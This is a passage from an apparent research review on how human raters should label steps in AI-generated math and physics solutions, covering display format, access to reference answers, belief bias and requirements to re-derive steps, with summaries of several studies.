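The results of Zhou and Lim are compatible because the two studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues stored each solution as a set of tagged facts, steps and calculations, and displayed the same content in four ways. Lim and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed the text, including its wording, its length and what counted as a step. Displaying the same reasoning more clearly can therefore help even if writing it more elaborately does not. The two kinds of change overlap somewhat,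 since turning a sentence into pseudo-code also rewords it.

Another reason for labelling projects not to rewrite solutions is that the labels must apply to the steps the model originally wrote. A second model that tidies up the text could remove a mistake or add one. Raters should see the original wording, whatever else is on the screen.

Real projects may not see gains as large as those Zhou and colleagues found. Their study and the one by Lim and colleagues used planted errors, which Yeadon and colleagues caution need not resemble the mistakes models actually make. The two experiments that used models' own mistakes, by Nguyen and colleagues and by Schröppel, found no overall improvement, but they also differ from the others in several other ways, so the type of error may not be the cause. The problems were also easy for the people judging them. An undergraduate can work out a grade-school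 problem while reading, but a rater who can't tell whether a step in an olympiad proof is valid gains little from seeing it more clearly.

### Hiding the steps that follow

Zhou and colleagues let participants move back and forth before giving a verdict. A stricter protocol hides each step until the rater has judged the one before it. This would stop a confident ending from influencing judgements of earlier steps, but it would also withhold any evidence the ending provides about those steps.

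The available test of display format is indirect because it used AI judges. Yeadon and colleagues showed eight judges physics solutions in two ways, both without the reference answer. In one condition, the judge saw the whole solution. In the other, it saw the solution only up to the current step and decided whether that step introduced the first error. Flagging any step counted as rejecting the solution.

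| Average across judges | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Flawed solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

Most of the fall in balanced accuracy here came from extra misses, although false alarms can also add up over so many separate decisions. The judge that raised the most false alarms wrongly flagged about 82% of sound solutions when shown one step at a time, and 92% when shown the whole solution. The most accurate judge wrongly flagged 3–4% either way.

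Yeadon and colleagues point out that the comparison changes several things at once. The stepwise condition hides later steps, splits up the text and asks for many decisions instead of one. It also tells the judge to assume that someone has already checked the earlier steps, which could make it less likely to return to an error it missed. People may respond differently, but these results give no reason to hide later steps from them. A protocol can still ask for a label on each step in turn while keeping the full solution visible and letting raters change earlier labels.

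### Solutions with a hundred steps or more

The solutions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had four to seven steps, and their graphs fitted on one screen. Reasoning models can write much longer solutions. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a long AI solution. Participants found such text repetitive and hard to keep in mind, and several could not connect conclusions to their premises where the model had branched or corrected itself.

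Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag that groups the steps into sections with short summaries, draws links between premises and conclusions, and keeps the original text alongside. An automatic checker marks suspicious steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. This rating is not evidence of better detection, because the researchers didn't compare the tool with plain text or measure how many errors users found.

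Users commented that the graphs became unreadable when one step fed into many others, because too many lines crossed. They also found it easier to spot a suspicious step than to explain what was wrong with it, particularly when the error was one of logic. Raters need to be able to explain the error to decide whether a flag is justified.

The automatic checker found 80% of the errors in 13 solutions averaging about 156 sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Many of the false flags arose because the checker wrongly flagged one step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. Showing raters these flags would make their labels less independent and might lead them to overlook errors the checker missed.

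Some controlled evidence suggests that diagrams help people follow long reasoning. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) found that two interactive visualisations gave readers a more accurate understanding of a model's reasoning than the raw text did, with less perceived effort. But readers can understand an argument without noticing that it is wrong. For long solutions, the safest use of a diagram is to take raters to the steps that a claim depends on, where they read and label the original text.

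## Whether raters see the reference answer

A rater can judge a solution with no reference, with the reference answer, or with a full reference solution. The rater can also give a first verdict without the answer, then see the answer and have the chance to revise.

Showing raters the reference answer could help them catch errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but make them miss errors in flawed solutions that still reach the right answer. A rater who sees that a solution's final answer differs from the reference knows that something has gone wrong before reading any steps. When the two answers match, the rater learns almost nothing about the steps and may read them less critically.

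### What projects show their raters

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues showed raters the correct final answer to each problem but not a reference solution. They thought the answer could help raters clear up misunderstandings, while a worked solution might bias them towards one method. Few solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer, so seeing it usually told raters that there was an error. They were mostly locating mistakes they already knew were there, so their labels are weak evidence of how well they would have noticed a mistake without the answer.

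Pandit and colleagues gave their mathematicians the official olympiad solutions to keep the grading consistent. The instructions described each solution as one valid approach and warned that there might be others. A final answer alone would often have been no use, because 78.5% of the items are open-ended. In a proof problem, for instance, the conclusion is already in the question.

A third project showed the answer with a warning. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had people without special expertise mark the first mistake in AI solutions to simple puzzles. The raters saw the correct answer and a note that solutions reaching it might still contain errors. For each of four tasks, the researchers selected 45 right-answer and 255 wrong-answer solutions. If raters marked more than 255 as flawed, the excess must be right-answer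 solutions:

| Task | Marked as flawed, out of 300 | Right-answer solutions marked as flawed, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 266 | at least 11 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 260 | at least 5 |
| Logical deduction | 294 | at least 39 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 238 | unknown |

In logical deduction, raters faulted the reasoning in at least 39 of the 45 solutions that reached the right answer. People can therefore fault the reasoning even when the answer matches, at least when the puzzle is short and the rules are clear.

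The arithmetic row shows that raters accepted every step they saw in at least 17 solutions whose final answers were visibly wrong. Raters may not have been able to see some of these errors, since Tyen and colleagues had removed a faulty first step that all the arithmetic solutions shared. But the result also shows that raters can see a wrong answer and still not find a wrong step.

None of these projects compared raters who saw a reference with raters who did not. Each practice has a plausible reason behind it, but no direct evidence.

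### How the answer can help

A reference answer can help a rater locate an error as well as notice that there is one. In the greatest-common-factor solution from PRM800K, the model's answer is 320,000 and the correct one is 40,000. The model's answer is too large by a factor of 8, or 2³, so the solution must have three extra factors of 2. This leads the rater to the wrong power of 2 in step 15, and then back to the bad factorisation in step 3.

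The example also shows how working backwards can go wrong. A rater who stops at step 15 has found a false statement but marked the wrong step. To get from step 15 back to step 3, the rater still has to check where each number came from.

The reference answer is especially useful to raters when every line of a solution is true but the solution answers a different question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals, getting about 0.09 instead of 192. A rater focused on checking the physics could miss this switch, but would notice it when comparing the model's answer with the reference.

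Omissions, which readers often overlook, may be another such case. If an omission changes the final answer, the mismatch with the reference answer gives the rater a reason to look for what is missing.

Showing raters the reference answer can also prevent false alarms, which is the benefit Lightman and colleagues had in mind. A rater who has misread the problem may think a sound step is wrong. If the rater sees that the solution reaches the correct answer, they have a reason to reread the problem before marking the step wrong.

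### What AI judges do with the answer

The most detailed experiment on answer access used AI models as judges, so it is only indirect evidence about people. Yeadon and colleagues took their 237 physics solutions from questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 were right-answer flawed solutions. Eight judges, ranging from fairly weak models to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, decided whether each solution contained an error and which step was the first false one. They did so under four conditions:

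- **Blind:** the judge saw only the problem and the solution.
- **Hint:** the judge also saw the reference answer, described as unverified and possibly wrong.
- **Certified:** the prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct, but warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.
- **Revise:** the judge saw its own blind verdict again, together with the certified answer, and could change the verdict.

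The researchers corrected any reference answers they had found to be faulty before using them here.

| Average across judges | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| Hint | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| Certified | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Revise | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Even an answer labelled as unverified produced nearly half of the gain in balanced accuracy. But the improvement in catching errors came entirely from solutions with wrong answers. With the certified answer, judges caught 29.9 percentage points more of these than when blind. They caught 8.3 points fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. There is no sign that the answer helped judges on these solutions, though the experiment doesn't establish that it made them worse. Six of the eight judges caught fewer of them,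 despite the warning in the prompt.

The published rates imply roughly these numbers of flags for an average judge:

| Type of solution | Total | Flagged blind | Flagged with certified answer | Flagged by comparing answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 54 | 79 | 83 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 24 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Sound | 130 | 45 | 32 | 0 |

The last column describes an imaginary judge who reads no reasoning and flags a solution only if its answer differs from the reference. This judge catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (77.6%) and accepts all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is 88.8%, higher than the best blind judge's 84.4%. But it misses the 24 flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and it can't locate any error.

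That score depends on *w*, the share of flawed solutions that have wrong answers. Comparing answers gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + *w*)/2, and here *w* is 83/107. The score would be 100% if every flawed solution had a wrong answer and 50%, no better than guessing, if none did. A project that shows raters the reference answer can therefore report a high balanced accuracy without learning whether they checked the reasoning.

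Scoring right-answer solutions separately avoids this problem, because comparing answers can't distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones within that group. On these solutions, the judges' average balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the certified answer and 59.7% with it. When they saw the answer, they flagged fewer sound solutions, but also fewer flawed ones.

The solutions that judges accepted were also hardly more reliable than those a simple answer check would accept. By the counts above, an average judge with the certified answer accepts about 116 solutions, of which about 15% are flawed. A computer that compared final answers would accept 154, of which 16% are flawed. The average judge also rejects 32 sound solutions. Individual judges differed widely, however, with a gap of 27 points between the best and worst in balanced accuracy with the certified answer.

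Localisation improved less than it appears to in the table of conditions. Judges who knew the answer flagged more flawed solutions, which gave them more chances to name the right step. Among the flawed solutions that judges flagged, they named the exact step in about 42% when blind and 45% when given the certified answer. They marked a step after the true first error in 20.9% of all flawed solutions when blind and 34.7% with the answer. This would happen if judges worked back from the final answer and stopped too soon, although Yeadon and colleagues did not establish that they did. The answer may help more when the error is clear. On the 19 solutions with an undisputed first error, exact localisation rose from 38% to 63%.

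Two weaknesses limit what the experiment shows about flawed solutions that reach the right answer. There were only 24 of them, and the lead author had to decide where the error was in 16. The people and AI models who labelled the solutions could also see the reference answer. If a matching answer makes errors harder to notice, some of the 130 solutions labelled sound may contain errors that the labellers missed too.

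### Revealing the answer after a first verdict

In the revise condition, judges learned the answer after giving a verdict and could then change it. Of the solutions they had first accepted, they flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of the flawed ones with right answers.

Judges also withdrew flags, some of them correct. Because being asked to reconsider may itself change a verdict, Yeadon and colleagues ran a control in which judges reconsidered without seeing the answer. Compared with that control, revealing the answer increased withdrawals by 41 percentage points on sound solutions, where withdrawing the flag was right, and by 19 points on flawed solutions that reached the right answer, where the original flag was correct.

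Asking raters for a first verdict before they see the answer therefore preserves a record of their earlier judgement, although the answer can still influence their final verdict. If a rater withdraws a correct flag, it stays on record and the project team can look at it again. A rater who sees the answer from the start may never raise the flag.

### Swapping the answer

Solutions with wrong answers may contain different kinds of error from flawed solutions with right answers, so comparing the two groups leaves some doubt about the cause. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they described as correct. Seven of the eight judges took part.

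In the first test, the researchers used 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own wrong answer as the reference. With this false reference, judges flagged the solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they saw no answer.

Seeing the false answer even led judges to accept solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge had named the exact first error without seeing a reference answer. The same judge accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when it saw the false answer that matched the solution, compared with 2 when it saw the true answer.

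The second test paired 50 sound solutions with wrong reference answers, which another model had given to the same questions. The flag rate rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of saying only that the conclusion disagreed with the reference. In a labelling project, a flag caused by such a mismatch would look like an ordinary error report.

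False reference answers also misled stronger judges. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference answer, but only 19% when it saw a false reference that matched the solution's answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% and 27%, respectively.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that this behaviour isn't necessarily irrational. If an answer is known to be correct, a solution's agreement with it is evidence that the solution is sound. But a labelling project already has that evidence from the answer check, and it employs raters to provide different evidence by examining the steps.

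### People and believable conclusions

People also judge an argument partly by its conclusion. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard asked students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

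The instructions told students to judge only the logic. Even so, they accepted far more arguments with believable conclusions:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid arguments accepted | 71% | 10% |

Students caught 90% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 29% when it was believable. Psychologists call this belief bias. A step rater who sees that a solution matches the reference answer is in a similar position, because they have good reason to believe its conclusion.

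Later work suggests that belief mainly changes how willing people are to accept an argument. In *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) also collected confidence ratings, which let them separate this willingness from people's ability to distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. They concluded that believability affected only the willingness. The AI judges' results on right-answer solutions look similar. When the judges had the certified answer, they accepted more solutions, both valid and invalid, and their balanced accuracy hardly changed.

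If step raters behave the same way, a matching answer would make them more lenient without making them less able to follow the reasoning. Stricter instructions might then offset some of the effect. But the students in the 1983 experiment had clear instructions and still showed a strong bias, so a warning alone may not be enough.

People also let outcomes affect how they judge the thinking behind a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to participants, who knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. Participants rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said outcomes should not count, but were still influenced by them.

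This evidence is indirect. The syllogisms had two premises rather than dozens of steps, and participants gave one verdict without locating an error. Conclusions were also believable because they fit everyday knowledge, not because they matched an answer key. Tyen and colleagues' ratings show that the bias is not overwhelming on simple puzzles. It could be stronger on hard problems, where checking a step takes more effort and it is easier to rely on whether the final answer matches the reference.

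### When the reference answer is wrong

The case for showing raters the reference answer assumes that the answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. If human raters reacted to a reference answer that conflicts with the solution as the AI judges in the experiment did, errors at this rate would make them wrongly flag about nine more of every hundred sound solutions.

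Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Yeadon and colleagues removed one about metal fatigue that required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The key used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A rater who saw only the key might blame a sound step for a mismatch caused by the ambiguous question.

Ansari and colleagues found many more problems by examining questions that a strong model seemed unable to answer. Physicists reviewed 98 questions from the same test that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had answered incorrectly on every attempt, according to the automatic grader. They attributed 86 of these failures to faulty materials, including ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. They attributed another four to the grader rejecting a correct answer, and only eight to mistakes by the model.

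These figures show that a mismatch with the key can be poor evidence of a model error, even on a well-known test. They don't mean that 88% of the test's keys are wrong, because the reviewers looked only at apparent failures. In some mismatches, the model's answer and the key are the same quantity written differently. On another physics test, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key gave it as √6*P*/18.

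Wrong answer keys become a bigger problem as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the mismatches between key and model. Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong, independent of the model's errors. If the model gets 30% of questions wrong, then among cases where exactly one of the two is wrong, the key is the wrong one in about 7%. If the model gets only 2% wrong, that share rises to about 60%.

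Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *TheoPhysEval*, which uses 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of them. The researchers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, the model's answer was right in each case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

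A protocol that shows the reference answer therefore has to let raters disagree with it. If a rater finds no wrong step in a solution whose answer differs from the reference, the form should accept "no error found" and send the question for review. Otherwise, the rater has to invent an error, and the project loses a chance to correct the reference answer. If a solution repeats a mistake in the reference answer, nothing prompts a review, and the swapped-answer test suggests that raters will find the mistake harder to see because the answers match.

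### Choosing what to show and when

Whether to show raters the reference answer depends on what the project still needs to know after a computer has compared the answers. If the project has selected only wrong-answer solutions and wants to know where they fail, it is reasonable to show the answer from the start. Raters don't have to detect that an error exists, and the answer may help them find it. The project should tell them in its guideline to trace the error back to its earliest source, since the AI judges tended to mark later steps when they knew the answer.

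When a solution's final answer matches the reference, the project still needs to know whether the reasoning is sound. One of Yeadon and colleagues' examples asks which property of a violin changes when a player fits a mute, and whether it goes up or down. The model correctly answered that a resonance frequency goes down, but explained this by saying that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. A rater who sees "down" in the answer key has one less reason to question the explanation.

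In a set that mixes right and wrong final answers, hiding the reference answer only for solutions that got it right would not work, because raters would soon realise that a missing reference answer meant a correct solution answer. The project has to treat all solutions alike, either by hiding every reference answer or by revealing every one after a first verdict.

The second option seems better because the first verdict measures whether the rater notices errors unaided, and the revealed answer can then help the rater locate errors and clear up misunderstandings. The project should store both verdicts and require a reason for each change. A rater who withdraws a flag should have to explain why the step is correct, because a matching final answer doesn't show that it is. A second person can then review the withdrawn flags.

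This procedure takes longer, and its benefits for human step raters are untested. People may also stick to a first verdict more than AI judges do, which would preserve correct flags but make false alarms harder to remove. A small trial could randomly assign raters to see the answer at the start, after a first verdict or never. It would need enough flawed solutions with correct final answers to measure separately how often raters miss the errors in them, and 24 would be too few.

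Showing raters a full reference solution requires more caution. It gives them intermediate results to compare with the model's, which could help them locate an error, and they may need it for problems they can't solve themselves. But if the model has used another method, most of those results won't appear in its solution. A rater may then mark an unfamiliar step as wrong, which is the bias that Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid. Pandit and colleagues' instruction to treat the reference as one valid approach addresses this risk, though nobody has measured how well it works.

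With proofs, there is usually no answer to withhold, because the question states the conclusion. A rater who knows that the theorem is true is like one who has seen that a final answer matches the reference. The students in Selden and Selden's study knew the theorem was true when they accepted an argument that assumed what it had to prove. A project can still withhold the reference proof until the rater has recorded a first verdict on the steps.

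## Requiring raters to work the steps out for themselves

When there is no reference answer, or the solution's answer matches the reference, raters have to work through a step themselves to get evidence about whether it is correct. But they can easily label a step without doing that work. Selden and Selden distinguish between agreeing with a line of a proof, which takes a conscious judgement, and merely reading it, which doesn't test the line even if it is correct.

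A protocol can require re-derivation, in which raters work through a step or problem themselves to check what is written. They might have to recompute each step, state the rule that justifies it, or solve the whole problem before reading the solution. A protocol can also require raters to commit to a verdict before they see any aid, such as a reference proof or an AI model's comments. This doesn't force them to re-derive anything, but it gives them more reason to.

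### One false proof under the four demands

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to check a set of arguments, including a false proof he had written as a foil. The theorem is that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The theorem is true. In condensed form, the argument runs:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, p₁ to pₙ.
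2. Let *a* = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4. Dividing *a* by 4 leaves remainder 1.
3. Any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1.
4. None of the listed primes divides *a*, because each divides the product but not 4.
5. So *a* has no prime factor that leaves remainder 1, which contradicts step 3.

Step 3 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The claim is easy to believe because the matching claim for remainder 3 is true. The product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1, so a number that leaves remainder 3 must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. But two factors that leave remainder 3 can have a product that leaves remainder 1, as 3 × 3 does.

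A rater who recomputes the steps will find nothing wrong. In step 2, each listed prime leaves remainder 1, so their product does too, and adding 4 doesn't change that. Step 4 also holds, and step 3 contains no calculation to repeat. Recomputing should expose arithmetic errors, such as the bad factorisation in the 20! solution, but it misses false general claims and passes any step that follows from a false premise. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, so a rater who copies step 3 into their own working will reach the same contradiction.

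Having to state the rule makes the rater ask why step 3 is true. The rater might reason that factors leaving remainder 3 can't multiply to give a number leaving remainder 1, but 3 × 3 is a counterexample. Trying an example also reveals the error, because if 5 were the only prime on the list, *a* would be 5 + 4 = 9, and step 3 would fail. Requiring raters to state the rule should expose unsupported jumps and theorems used outside their conditions. This requirement doesn't help when the rater has the same misconception, because someone who misremembers the result about remainder 3 will cite it as the rule and accept the step.

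Solving the problem first is most useful when the problem has a definite answer, because if the rater's answer differs, one of the two solutions contains a mistake. It should also expose misread questions and missing cases, because the rater works out what a solution needs before reading one. It helps less with this proof. A standard correct proof uses a different number, (2p₁p₂…pₙ)² + 1, and needs nothing like step 3. Finding that proof would mainly confirm that the theorem is true, which could make the rater more lenient. A rater who adapted the familiar proof for remainder 3 might write the same false step.

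Committing to a verdict preserves a record of what the rater found alone, as does revealing a reference answer only after a first verdict. Committing to a verdict doesn't expose any error by itself.

Raters will also make mistakes in their own working. Suppose a rater recomputes 95% of steps correctly, and one in five of the rater's mistakes on wrong steps matches the mistake in the solution. Comparing the two results would miss only 1% of wrong steps, but it would cast doubt on 5% of sound steps and therefore on about 40% of sound ten-step solutions. Raters should therefore recheck both versions when the results differ, before they flag anything. The 1% figure is probably too low for plausible errors, since raters could easily make the same mistakes.

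### Two projects that require such work

In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) built a test set of AI-written mathematics questions and answers. Their annotators had to solve each question before judging whether it was correct. If it was faulty, they chose an error type and justified the choice in writing. For the answers, they checked the question first, then the answer, and again had to justify any error they reported.

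Solving first makes particular sense here because half of the 4,000 questions were faulty. Some left out a necessary condition, and others contained conditions that contradicted each other. A rater who tries to solve a question gets stuck where a missing condition is needed, while one who only follows a solution may not notice the gap if the solution assumes a condition without stating it.

Annotators agreed well on whether answers were correct, with a kappa of 0.87 for questions based on grade-school problems and 0.76 for those based on competition problems. But this doesn't show that solving the questions first helped, because Liang and colleagues had no comparison group that rated answers without doing so. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because annotators who share a misconception can agree on a wrong rating.

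In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues set a similar requirement for each step. Annotators could accept a step only if the solution had correctly stated and applied every result that the step used. In the false proof about primes, this standard would lead an annotator who was unsure about step 5 back to step 3, which step 5 depends on.

The annotators had the official solutions, so they could apply this standard without first solving the problems. Raters who know what a sound step needs can still apply the standard carelessly. Asking them to write down the justification would let the project see whether they had checked.

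### Experiments on checking proofs

Studies of how students and mathematicians check proofs offer some evidence on these demands, but none randomly assigned readers to do or skip the extra work.

The eight students in Selden and Selden's study tried to prove the theorem about multiples of 3 themselves before judging the four arguments, and two succeeded. Seven students eventually rejected the argument that assumed n = 3m, but only the two who had proved the theorem explained that this argument established the converse. This fits the idea that solving a problem first helps a reader see the structure of someone else's solution. But students who can prove a theorem are probably better at checking proofs anyway, and the study had no comparison group that judged the arguments without first trying to prove the theorem.

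Solving first also misled one of these two students. She had made a false start before finding her proof, and she later thought she saw the same misstep in another of the arguments, saying that the writer was "doing it the way I wanted to". That argument was invalid, but for different reasons. A rater who made this kind of mistake in step-level rating would correctly reject the argument but mark the wrong step.

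Some students accepted an argument with a blatant gap even after trying unsuccessfully to prove the theorem themselves. The argument started from n² = 3x, rewrote it as n·n = 3x, and immediately concluded that 3 divides n. Filling that gap would amount to proving the theorem. Only four of the eight students rejected the argument at first, and two accepted it in their final judgement.

The students also described their checking as more thorough than it was. Several said they would test a proof with an example, but few showed any sign of doing so. Merely advising raters to try an example may therefore have little effect, but a form that asks them to enter the example is harder to ignore.

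Raters' reasons can also show whether a correct verdict came from a real check. Alcock and Weber (2005), whose results Weber summarises, gave 13 mathematics students a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six students rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. A form that recorded only verdicts would have counted all six as successes. Most of the 13 hadn't worked out what principle would justify the steps and checked whether it was valid.

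Inglis and Alcock used the false proof about primes in their eye-tracking experiment. All 12 mathematicians rejected it, compared with 10 of the 18 students. The students didn't have to explain their verdicts, so some of those 10 may have rejected it for the wrong reason.

Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers' eyes moved from one line of the proof to the previous line and back. They treated this movement as a possible search for a warrant, their term for the unstated rule connecting the two lines. They also classified each step from one line to the next by whether it needed a warrant. On average, mathematicians made 14.9 more of these eye movements where a warrant was needed than where it wasn't, and students made 5.0 more.

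Inglis and Alcock conclude that the mathematicians probably put more effort into finding warrants. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because six of the eight transitions between lines needed a warrant. If the figures are total counts, as they appear to be, readers who looked back more often at every transition would also show a larger difference between the two kinds of transition. Eye movements also can't show what a reader was thinking.

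Both groups looked back more where a warrant was needed, so students may have recognised the need for a reason but put less effort into finding one. If so, a prompt could help. Inglis and Alcock suggest training readers to decide whether a step needs a warrant, infer what it is and then evaluate it. They base this on research into self-explanation, in which readers explain a text to themselves. In one experiment they cite, school students who did this with a biology text learned more than students who read it twice. In another, short training in the method raised scores on a comprehension test by 30%. These experiments measured how well people understood texts, not whether they noticed errors.

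Asking for a reason could also increase false alarms. Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected the argument that Selden and Selden considered a valid proof. One of them said the argument had most of the ingredients but didn't put them in the right order or explain them. If raters have to justify every step, some will mark a sound step wrong because the solution doesn't spell out its reason. The form should therefore separate "this step is false" from "I could not find a justification".

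Raters also shouldn't have to justify each step with a formal rule. The mathematicians Weber studied sometimes checked a step by constructing a rigorous proof of it, but they also used informal arguments and examples. An example can refute a general claim, as 9 does in the false proof, but a few examples that work don't prove one. Raters should be free to choose how they check a step, provided they record what they did.

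### Committing to a verdict before seeing help

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known early test of having people decide before they see AI advice. It compared ordinary AI advice, shown with an explanation, with several designs meant to make people think harder, including one that required this initial decision. Together, the designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Because this result combines several designs, it doesn't show how much an initial decision helps by itself.

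A more recent experiment shows that an initial judgement may do little to protect people who can't work out the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 UK freelancers through Upwork. Over several weeks, each participant answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

For each question, participants first used a slider to say how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, a model now long outdated, and adjusted their estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

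The guidance gave no overall advantage. The table shows the share of questions on which participants favoured the correct answer at the end, with a 50:50 estimate counting as half correct:

| Participants | With guidance | Without guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of recruits (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second group of recruits (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| All (106) | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

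Guidance appeared to do harm in the first group of recruits but not in the second. The separate analysis of the two groups was exploratory, so it is weak evidence of harm. But a planned analysis of participants' estimates found that those with guidance improved slightly less than those without.

The model answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly, so a participant who accepted every answer would have done at least as well as the average participant in either condition, without doing 16 hours of research.

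Trying to verify the model's answers also made participants more confident in the wrong ones. On the 12 questions that the model got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose when they read it and rose again after they tried to verify it, both with and without guidance. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong.

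People who weighed their findings correctly should not show this pattern. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a participant gave to the model's answer. Each finding should change the log odds by the logarithm of how many times more likely that finding is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the average of these changes can't be positive. The rise therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to supporting findings or too little to the absence of better support. Twelve questions is a small sample, though, and the available information about them may have been unusually misleading.

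Judging by their explanations, many participants became more confident because they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model. One who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

The guidance wasn't good enough to counteract it. Experts reviewed the model's suggested research questions for the 12 answers it got wrong. They thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, or 55% of those the model had labelled high priority. Every set contained at least one useful question, but participants had no reliable way to recognise it. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

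The experiment doesn't test whether committing first helps, because every participant gave an initial estimate. It does show a limit of the method. The average log odds correspond to an initial probability of only about 54% for the correct answer, close to a guess, so participants had almost nothing of their own to weigh against the model's answer. A step rater who can't tell whether a lemma is true is in much the same position. Committing first is more promising when raters can do some of the work themselves.

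People who lack the knowledge to check an answer may also defer without saying so. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who consulted a language model on hard factual questions did better than people or the model alone. In 399 attempts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the correct answer and 5.6 when they did not. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Another possible explanation is that harder questions led to longer conversations. But a step rater who deferred in the same way would accept every step they couldn't check, unless the form offered a "not sure" option.

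Making people consider the opposite answer may work better. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 online participants discuss difficult two-choice questions with a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, participants who talked to it 69%, and others who first read its arguments for both answers 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. A rating form could similarly ask raters for the best reason to doubt a step before they label it, although this evidence comes from whole answers and model-written arguments.

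### Looking something up and working it out

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment did a lot of checking, but mostly by reading the model's answer and then looking for information about it, rather than by re-deriving it. Searching for a claim tends to return material on the same topic, and much of that material will agree with some part of the answer whether or not the answer is right. A rater who re-derives a step works from what the problem gives, and so may reach a different result from the model's.

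If a rater checks the false proof about primes by searching for the theorem, they will learn that it is true. Searching for similar proofs will turn up the valid one for remainder 3, which looks much the same. Both findings seem to support the argument, and neither tests step 3. But calculating *a* with 5 as the only prime on the list gives 9, which immediately shows that the argument fails.

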